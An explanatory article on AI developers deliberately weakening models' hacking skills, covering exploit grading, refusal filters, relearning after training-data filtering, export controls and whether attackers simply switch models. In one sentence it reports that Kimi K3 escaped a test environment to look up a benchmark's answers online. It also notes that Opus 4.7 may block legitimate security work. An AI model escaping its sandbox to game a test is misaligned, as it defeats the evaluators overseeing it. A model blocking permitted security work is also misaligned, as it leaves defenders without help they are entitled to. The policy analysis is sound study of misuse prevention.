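# Deliberately weakened cybersecurity skills in released AI models: reasons, methods and verification

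## What it means to weaken a model on purpose

In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.7. During training, the company had experimented with lowering the model's skill at attacking computer systems. In October 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

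Both companies wanted to keep their models good at programming while lowering a closely related ability, offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find flaws in software or networks and turn them into working attacks. When a developer lowers this capability intentionally, by any method, the result is a deliberate reduction. A general limit is a weakness at these tasks that nobody intended, which can occur because the model is small, its training went into other things, or it is not very good at anything. The two can produce the same test score, so outsiders have trouble checking a developer's claim.

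### What an attack consists of

An attack on software usually starts with a vulnerability, a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. Finding a vulnerability is one skill. Writing an exploit, the code that uses it, is a second skill, and a model that has the first may still be far from the second. Developers publish a system card, a document on tests and safeguards, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one way to grade a model's progress from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The model gets an entry point into an open-source program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns the lowest mark for crashing the program by corrupting its memory. It earns higher marks, in order, for writing to memory where it should not, writing to an address it chooses, and writing a value it chooses to that address. For the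 top mark, it must take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions, which would let an attacker direct what the program does.

A model can be nearly as good as another at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In this test, Opus 5 got some result on 79.4% of the programs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model. But Opus 5 reached the top mark on only 4 programs, while Mythos 5 reached it on 13.

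The third skill is moving through a network, which matters because an exploit may give an attacker access to one machine when the data worth stealing is on another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests narrower skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography, on tasks that range from novice to expert level. It also builds simulated networks with old software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and a model has to combine these weaknesses to get from one machine to the next. According to AISI findings published by Anthropic, an early version of Opus 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI adds that the network had no active defenders and that the model was given a starting point and an objective.

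Nearly all of this is dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. A program's maintainers have to find its flaws before attackers do, and they read the code in the same way. Exploits also have legitimate uses. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks, and a working exploit proves that a flaw matters. Anthropic sells a product for defenders, and its *Claude Security is now in public beta* says in a footnote that Opus 4.7 may block some legitimate security work, and directs affected organisations to a programme of exemptions.

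Deciding which cybersecurity requests to block is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 sorts them into three tiers. The company blocks requests for computer worms and similar tools, which have almost no benign use. It also blocks exploit development by default, although it expects some benign uses, and it allows searches for vulnerabilities. For the stronger Opus 5, however, Anthropic let ordinary users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries, the form in which companies ship programs without their source. Defenders usually have the source code, which attackers tend to lack. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

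### Inability, refusal and restricted access

Suppose a user sends a model a version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and the patch for one of its security flaws. The user asks for an exploit that runs code of their choice on an unpatched copy. There are three different reasons the user might not get the exploit.

The model may be unable to write the exploit. In that case it accepts the task and makes a real attempt, working for a long time and perhaps making V8 crash, but returns something that does not run the user's code. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was close to a pure example of inability without refusal. Government agencies gave it 41 tasks of this sort, and TechInformed reported that it achieved code execution on none of them, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

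A model may also be able to do a task but refuse. The user then sees a refusal, or a notice that the service has blocked the request. Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model, and the filters around it, that stop it from giving help it could give. SecurityWeek lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the things that Opus 5 blocks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was given a description of a known flaw in a real open-source project. It reproduced the flaw 78.8% of the time with safeguards off and 1.0% of the time with them on, though its skill was the same in both runs. A variant is fallback, in which the service passes a blocked request to a weaker model, which answers instead. Anthropic does this with cyber requests for Claude Fable 5, which it sends to Opus 4.8.

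A model may also have the skill but be unavailable to the user. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work, according to reporters Ding and Anderson. In a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with no safeguards, Mythos Preview wrote a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials by Anthropic's count, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Exemption schemes are a milder way to restrict access. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some blocks for security professionals who apply and qualify.

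News reports often treat these cases as one. In a November 2026 article about Chinese developers reducing offensive capability, Ding and Anderson group Tencent with Alibaba and Z.AI. Tencent reduced cyber functions in its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, and Z.AI reviewed its GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing it. Ding and Anderson also report scaled-down offensive abilities at Alibaba, but withholding a model's weights or reviewing it doesn't remove any of its skills.

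The distinction matters most for models with open weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it on private machines and retrain it. The developer can then no longer restrict access, and filters on its servers don't affect copies that run elsewhere. Outsiders can also remove or alter the safeguards that come with the files, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out. The remaining protection is the model's lack of skill, and even that may be temporary if the new owner can restore the skill through further training, which researchers call relearning.

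### How a model is made, and where a developer can step in

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Anthropic's collection mixes web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models wrote. Developers already clean this material, partly with classifiers that sort documents by content, and they could use the same tools to leave out a subject. Security is hard to leave out because ordinary programming text is full of bugs and their fixes.

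Many developers then add mid-training, which continues the same kind of learning on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. A developer can shape a skill with less work at this stage because it is already selecting the texts deliberately.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is where a model learns to carry out long tasks rather than just describe them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. At that scale, a developer may teach attack skills unintentionally. The News International reports that Moonshot found vulnerability-research tasks among its environments and cyber content in its mid-training text, and removed both.

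A developer can also train a model to do worse at attacks. One way is unlearning, which is further training on a finished model, meant to remove particular knowledge or skills. Anthropic says in its announcement of Opus 4.7 that its experiment took place "during [the model's] training", but doesn't name a stage or method.

The remaining interventions leave the skill in place. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and can add filters around it at deployment. Anthropic filters Opus 5 in two steps. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second model, which decides whether to block the conversation. Before release, the developer also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which is useful for measuring what the model can do when it does not refuse. Finally, the developer can choose who gets access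 to the model.

### Words for comparing models

Calling a model weakened requires a comparison, commonly with a more capable model from the same developer, often one with restricted access. Opus 4.7 is compared with Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 with Mythos 5 or its successor Mythos 5.1, which beats Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. However, the more capable models are better at nearly everything. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, so some of the gap between them on attacks would probably exist without any deliberate weakening.

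In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged Opus 4.7's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, even though its score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, had risen from 53.4%. A successful attempt to weaken the model's cyber skill would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

A developer can measure the effect of a deliberate reduction much more cleanly by testing the released model against a version trained the same way but without the reduction. Moonshot did this for K3.1 Pro and reported that the released model scored 81.0% on its internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for the other version. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the figures.

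Any such score also depends on how the testers ran the model. The harness is the software, tools and budget a model works with during a test. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the model's best performance. On ExploitBench, a set of V8 tasks like the request above, Anthropic allowed each model 300 turns and tried the harness with and without prompts to continue when the model tried to stop early. The prompts raised Opus 4.8's average score from 5.02 to 5.45 out of 16. A low score may therefore reflect only weak elicitation. It may also come from sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance by the model itself rather than a reduction made by the developer. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no instance of sandbagging.

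Success within k attempts, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial control network in 3 of 10 attempts. If p is 0.3, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 97% of the time. A reduction that cut p from 0.6 to 0.3 would halve the chance of success on a single try, but would lower the chance over ten tries only from 99.99% to 97%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model may fail some tasks however often it tries, so the formula overstates the attacker's chances. Even so, a reduction that looks large on the first attempt can make little difference against an attacker who can keep trying.

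### Which releases used what

Anthropic's descriptions changed after Opus 4.7. The introduction and cyber section of the Opus 4.8 card describe filters and mention no reduction in training. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says that it did not optimise the model for cyber capability, and attributes the model's cyber skill to its general ability. For Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) made the stronger claim that Anthropic deliberately withheld such training, and that it had done the same with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's statement is weaker because a developer can have no plan to teach a skill without deciding to avoid teaching it. Neither amounts to lowering a skill that the model would otherwise have.

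Across all runs on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic attributes the gain to general improvement. Omitting special training did not keep the skill low, so the list below counts only four models as reductions: Opus 4.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and, according to Ding and Anderson, the newest Qwen.

- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access.
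- April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7: experimental reduction in training, with filters on top.
- May 28, 2026, Claude Opus 4.8: filters.
- June 2026, Claude Fable 5: filters, with fallback to Opus 4.8.
- June 2026, Claude Mythos 5: restricted access.
- June 30, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5: filters; no targeted cyber training.
- July 24, 2026, Claude Opus 5: filters that let source-code searches through; no targeted cyber training.
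- August 2026, GLM-5.3: security review and warnings before the release of open weights.
- October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro: reduction by removing training data; open weights planned by November 4.
- November 2026, Hy4: reduction before release.
- Reported in November 2026, Alibaba's newest Qwen: weights withheld, offensive abilities reportedly scaled down.

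## Why developers do it, and the case against

### The reasons developers give

In April 2026 Anthropic said that it would keep Mythos Preview restricted and test new safeguards on less capable models first. It released Opus 4.7 that month with filters as well as the experimental reduction in cyber skills. Testing on weaker models first makes sense if a developer expects its filters to fail sometimes. If a filter misses a request for an exploit, less damage follows when the model can't write a good one, and the developer still learns from the failure. Deliberately lowering the model's skill reduces the potential damage further. But this argument only applies during the trial period. Once the filters work well enough, it is no longer a reason to keep the model weak, which fits Anthropic's reliance on filters for its later Opus models.

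Moonshot could not stage its release that way, because its filters stay on its own servers when other people download the weights. The Indian Express quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, the absolute frontier includes closed American models, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, interprets the aim more narrowly, as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On that reading the cuts made a difference. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that it would have beaten with 90.5% without the cuts.

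On either reading, Moonshot's limit depends on what other developers have released rather than on a fixed level of danger, so it will rise again whenever a rival publishes a stronger model. Even with its skills reduced, K3.1 Pro exploits flaws far more often than the earlier K3, which scored 33.3% on the same test.

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November that the cyber ability of models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", with biological ability soon to follow. He was talking about AI models in general, so the remark is better evidence of Tencent's worries than of what the company changed in Hy4.

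Open weights add a reason to act before release, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's warning that the growing cyber skill of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer therefore has to decide in advance how much skill is acceptable, without knowing what tools attackers will later build around the model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness. He added that no current method can eliminate a model's risk.

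Delay has some value even if every skill eventually becomes common. While only trusted organisations have a strong model, software maintainers can use it to find flaws and ship fixes. That period seems to be getting shorter. In early 2025 open models were six to ten months behind closed ones, according to an AISI estimate reported by The Decoder, and the gap has since shrunk to between four and seven months. The security firm Irregular also saw quick progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Irregular later found K3 substantially more reliable over long attack sessions than the open models it had evaluated before.

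Z.ai warned organisations before it published GLM-5.3's weights, which was a way to give defenders time without weakening the model. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Z.ai released the model on August 14 and its weights two weeks later. If the warnings went out around August 14, the recipients had about two weeks before anyone could run GLM-5.3 privately. That is long enough to install existing fixes, but probably too short to write new ones for old systems.

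### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers may also have a legal reason. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The official text is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement 48. The ministries invited comments until November 15. The additions were still a draft on November 17, when the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) published *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

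The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Before exporting any technology on the list, a company must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and it covers exports already under way. JT&N stresses that registration is not the same as a licence.

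Two of the AI entries deal directly with attacks, and the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises them in English. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code or keeps altering it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above certain benchmarks would need an export licence. JT&N describes vulnerability discovery as having both defensive and potential offensive uses. In answers reproduced in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry argued for controlling malicious-code technology because non-state groups or malicious actors who acquired it could endanger both China's national security and humanity's common security.

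A separate entry would reach large models regardless of their skill at attacks. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights;
- a place in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

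ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as one of only four Chinese models since mid-2024 above the size limit. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. Leaving hacking material out of that training doesn't make the model smaller, so Moonshot can't have avoided this listing by doing so.

The rules are more lenient towards open models than the size limit suggests. The AI controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source exports, which would let a company more or less register and proceed. Akin says these licences are available for restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has a reason to keep its model well clear of the malicious-code ban. Whether the ban would cover a general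 model that can write exploits depends on the thresholds and on how officials read the final wording.

The rules are easier still for a company that doesn't release its weights. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection to the model on the company's own servers), and this would not count as an export. Putting the same model on infrastructure abroad would. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model after the draft appeared, a choice that fits these rules well.

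Ding and Anderson present the Chinese releases as following the government's draft proposal, but the dates support this only in part. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about seven weeks before the draft. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro a week after the draft, which seems too little time to change the training data, retrain a model of that size and test it against another version. However, the ministry said it had consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal early. Tencent and Alibaba acted in November, when the proposal was widely known.

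Beijing's motives may not be purely about safety either. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagreed in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), pointing out that China holds a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber skills as strategic assets. A developer could comply with such a rule without sharing any of the safety concerns that Moonshot and Tencent express.

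### Would attackers use another model anyway?

Even if developers are sincere about their reasons, weakening a model prevents harm only to the extent that attackers would have used it and the next best model they can get is less capable than the unweakened version.

A little arithmetic makes this testable. Let s₀ be the success rate of the model without the reduction, s₁ the success rate of the released model, and r that of the best alternative an attacker can get. Someone who would have used the unreduced model now takes the better of the two that remain. The reduction lowers that person's success rate by

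s₀ − max(s₁, r),

or by nothing at all if r is as high as s₀. In Moonshot's figures, s₀ is 90.5, s₁ is 81.0 and r is 85.7, the score of V4.1-Flash. An attacker who switches to DeepSeek's model loses 4.8 points, whereas the gap between Moonshot's two versions is 9.5. On this test, then, a rival's model makes up about half of what Moonshot took away.

These figures are weak evidence about real attacks. They come from Moonshot's own test and are unverified. The test may also be fairly easy, since K3 solved a third of it but achieved code execution on none of the 41 V8 tasks that government agencies set. Models a few points apart near the top of an easy test could be much further apart on hard targets, or even rank in the opposite order. ChinaTalk reports that no DeepSeek model exceeds 2 trillion parameters, so V4.1-Flash should need less memory than K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion class,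 which gives attackers with limited hardware a further reason to choose it.

The same comparison supports Moonshot's case for publishing K3.1 Pro at all. An attacker who already has V4.1-Flash, which scores 85.7%, gains nothing on this test from the reduced K3.1 Pro, which scores 81.0%. The unreduced version would have given that attacker another 4.8 points. Critics who say the reduction achieved little because V4.1-Flash was available must also accept that publishing the reduced model does little harm.

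There is some evidence that attackers already use an alternative to Kimi. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. They add that open models attract hackers, who can run them locally and change their settings, and that DeepSeek's have proved particularly popular. The number of countries indicates how widely the hackers operated, but not how much the model contributed, how many attacks would have failed without it, or whether the same people would have moved to an unreduced K3.1 Pro.

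The best alternative also has to be one that attackers can use. The strongest closed models often score higher than open ones, but TechInformed notes that the agencies tested the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison with their safeguards disabled. The public versions have those safeguards on. For most attackers, r is therefore the skill of the best open model, or whatever skill they can get from a closed model despite its filters. Weakening an open model does more good when other companies' filters work.

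Rivals can also catch up with a model whose developer restricts it. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's flow in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the restricted model, in April. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to it on these tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which combined several benchmarks, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

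On this evidence, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders between four and five more months. That is a benefit if they used the time, and it is about as much as one company can achieve when others are close behind. The others may not even be trying to catch up in cyber skills. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber skills improved faster during post-training, the stage after pretraining, than it had expected.

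The usual reply to the objection that rivals will fill the gap is that restraint can spread. If DeepSeek had kept V4.1-Flash at or below 81%, and no other open model scored higher, Moonshot's cuts would have lowered the best score available to attackers by the full 9.5 points. Ding and Anderson describe reduced models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot within a few weeks of one another, which is a start. But DeepSeek isn't among the developers they name as holding back, and one strong open model is enough to set r for everybody. An agreement among the leading open developers could slow the next rise in r, though it couldn't make V4.1-Flash unavailable to people who already have it.

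### What defenders lose

Moonshot itself has made part of the case against weakening models. It argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. For example, a hospital with twenty-year-old software and no security team gains more from a free model that finds flaws than a large bank does, but it loses part of that benefit if Moonshot weakens the model's ability to find them.

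One reply is that developers can cut attack skills while leaving most defensive skills in place. Moonshot says it kept K3.1 Pro's general coding ability, and Ding and Anderson write that the recent Chinese models combine weaker offence with improved "defensive aptitude". This is plausible for writing patches or reviewing settings, but less so for finding vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders do in much the same way. Moonshot's cyber test involved both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and its combined score doesn't show which of these skills fell.

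Another reply is that defenders can apply for access to stronger models. These programmes suit organisations with security staff and time for the paperwork, but the neglected systems in Moonshot's own argument mostly belong to organisations that have neither.

Defenders can also switch models. If switching to V4.1-Flash limits an attacker's loss to 4.8 points, it does the same for a defender, at least on Moonshot's test. It would be inconsistent to claim both that the reduction is useless because attackers will switch and that it seriously harms defenders who could do the same. But a company's policies or contracts may rule out certain foreign models, and criminals face no such restriction. The reduction could then hurt a law-abiding user more than a criminal. A count of the models that security teams actually use would help to show how often this happens.

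### Safety, compliance or sales

Weakening a model can also be good for business, because a company that says its model was too skilled at hacking to publish in full is advertising the model. Moonshot's figure of 90.5% shows customers and investors what the company could have released. Moonshot also had other reasons to want a reputation for care. K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online, and in July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reports.

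A developer can also make money by restricting access to its strongest models. If customers can't download Alibaba's newest Qwen, those who want the full model have to use it through Alibaba. Anthropic's strongest models go to organisations that it selects, and a weaker public model makes that access more valuable. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot, by contrast, can keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies start hosting Kimi K3, and wide adoption extends its influence even where it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Moonshot therefore has a commercial interest in publishing weights, and perhaps in removing whatever might make a hosting company or a government object to them.

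None of this proves that the stated reasons are false. A reduction in a model's cybersecurity skills protects people equally whether the company made it out of conscience or to please a regulator. Motives matter mainly for predicting what the company will do next. If a competitor pulls ahead, a developer that cares about misuse will probably keep the reduction, while one that wanted good publicity may quietly reverse it.

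The public record rules out a few explanations. Chinese export law can't explain Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7, which took place in another country six months before the draft. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, and it later lifted the restrictions. That request can't explain the experiment either, because Opus 4.7 was already out. The size limit in the Chinese draft can't explain Moonshot's data cuts, for the reason given above, although the malicious-code ban still might.

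Moonshot's chart is modest evidence that the company's motive was not purely marketing. A company interested only in publicity could have announced its restraint without showing that the released model scored below a direct competitor. But the chart also shows the 90.5% figure, which makes Moonshot look good.

The evidence does little to show which motives drove Alibaba and Tencent. Safety, the draft rules and sales would all lead Alibaba to withhold its weights, and Ding and Anderson quote no explanation from the company. Tencent's cuts to Hy4 are consistent with both Yao's warning and a wish to avoid the ban.

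Later decisions could make the companies' motives clearer. If the final rules make open release easy and Alibaba still withholds its weights, compliance would be a poor explanation, though safety and sales would both remain possible. If Moonshot began selling the 90.5% version to any paying customer, it would be hard to see its cuts as mainly a safety measure. Selling it only to vetted defenders would not settle the motive, because a company could do that either to limit misuse or to offer a premium product.

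## Removing security material from the training data

Data filtering means finding the material that would teach a model an unwanted skill and leaving it out of training. Moonshot and Tencent both say they reduced their models' cybersecurity skills this way. The aim is for the model never to acquire the skill, which matters most for open weights. According to Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI who writes about Chinese AI, a September 2026 report by Z.ai and Concordia AI named filtering as a possible answer to the misuse of open models. How well filtering works depends on how cleanly the developer can separate the unwanted skill from the ones it wants to keep.

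### How a developer filters data

The developer first decides what counts as security material. A guide to exploiting the Linux kernel clearly does. A bug report about a program that crashes on long file names is harder to classify, since it may describe a vulnerability without using the word. A textbook chapter on how programs manage memory is useful to both exploit writers and ordinary programmers. A definition broad enough to exclude such texts also removes material that makes the model a good programmer, while a narrower one leaves in some of what an attacker needs.

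Next, the developer searches the collection for security material. There are hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and running a large model over every page would cost too much. A keyword search is cheap but imprecise, and may flag the word "injection" on a page about vaccines. A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, uses much more of the context to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the unwanted subject. The developer sets a threshold and removes the documents whose probability is above it.

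When security material is rare, even an accurate classifier can remove more harmless documents than security documents. If 1% of a million documents are security material, a classifier that flags 95% of those and 2% of everything else will remove 9,500 security documents and miss 500. It will also remove 19,800 harmless documents, about two-thirds of everything it removes. Raising the threshold for removal would keep many of these but let more security material through.

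Reinforcement-learning tasks need a separate search, because what a task teaches depends on what its automatic check rewards. For example, a task might give the model an image library that crashes on certain files. The task is ordinary debugging if the check rewards repairing the library, but it trains the first step of an attack if the check rewards producing a file that triggers the crash. A keyword search of the code can't distinguish the two tasks, because the code and the bug are the same in both.

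Finally, the developer trains the model on the remaining data and tests it, ideally comparing it with a second version trained on the unfiltered data. Training a second version is expensive for the largest models. The tests should cover the skills the developer wanted to keep as well as the one it wanted to remove.

### A documented case from biology

AI companies rarely describe their filters in detail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, published its own code, data and models.

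The researchers wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and they measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective mid-training material.

The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in without further review. The rest went to a classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 examples of risky biology, general biology and other text. Because the classifier reviewed only about 9% of the documents, it used just 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

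The researchers compared two strengths of filter. The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier, which eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but kept flagged mid-training documents that the classifier rated harmless. These were almost half of those flagged, so the share removed from the mid-training set fell to 4.96%. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not get less training than the others.

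The original WMDP-Bio test was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had undergone circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

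The team then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), while earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred. The filtered models also did not regain the knowledge when retrained on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Filtering is therefore a much stronger protection than those safeguards, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined group could use far more computing power.

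The filtered models could still use the removed information when someone supplied it. They did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, in which the researchers gave them a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking fixed this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false biology during mid-training, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents taught the models the vocabulary and helped them guess.

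### What changes when the subject is hacking

The researchers say their approach can serve other subjects. A developer can easily adapt the pipeline to security by replacing the keyword list and the labelled examples, but the results are less likely to carry over.

WMDP-Bio tests facts, such as which mutations appeared in an experiment, that a model can't work out if it has never read them. Exploiting software is mostly a skill, and a capable programmer with the code and a debugger can learn much of it by trial and error. Models learn this way during reinforcement learning, which was not used to train any of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

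The open-book weakness also matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, where the missing passage may be hard to find. An attacker's most important document is often the target's source code, and if the software is open source, anyone can paste that code into the prompt.

Filtering may also weaken related skills. The finding of no loss concerns subjects outside biology. For a hacking filter, the closely related subject is programming, which is what many customers want the model for. A filter that removed 8% of documents, half of them harmless, could do real damage to the model's programming ability if the harmless half were good writing about bugs.

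A model's resistance to retraining also depends on when filtering starts. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day of training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the removals it describes concern mid-training and reinforcement learning. Leaving material out at those later stages can't erase what K3 had already learned, so K3.1 Pro can't be assumed to withstand 10,000 steps of retraining. Its resistance to retraining after release needs separate evidence.

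### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rising steadily as the company added post-training. The company traced the rise to security texts and tasks, which it then removed from mid-training and reinforcement learning.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, which consists of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. Because the flaws are recent, the model is less likely to have seen a published exploit during training. Mitigations, the defences that make a flaw harder to exploit, stay switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution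 rather than just a crash. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

The hint shortens the search for the flaw, so the score mainly reflects skill at exploitation rather than at finding flaws.

The removal lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for K3. Successes fell by about a tenth, but the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. An attacker with three attempts still succeeds about four times in five.

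If all tasks are equally hard, turning round the formula for success within k attempts gives the rate for a single attempt from the score s within three:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3).

This gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. Both figures are too low because real tasks vary in difficulty. At the extreme, if a model either always or never solves a given task, extra attempts don't help and the average success rates per attempt are 90.5% and 81.0%. First-attempt scores would show the actual rates.

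The model kept most of its improvement over K3 despite the removal. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The reduction is proportionally larger for single attempts. K3's score corresponds to roughly 13% per attempt under the same assumptions, so the removal reduced a 42-point gain by about 12 points, or more than a quarter.

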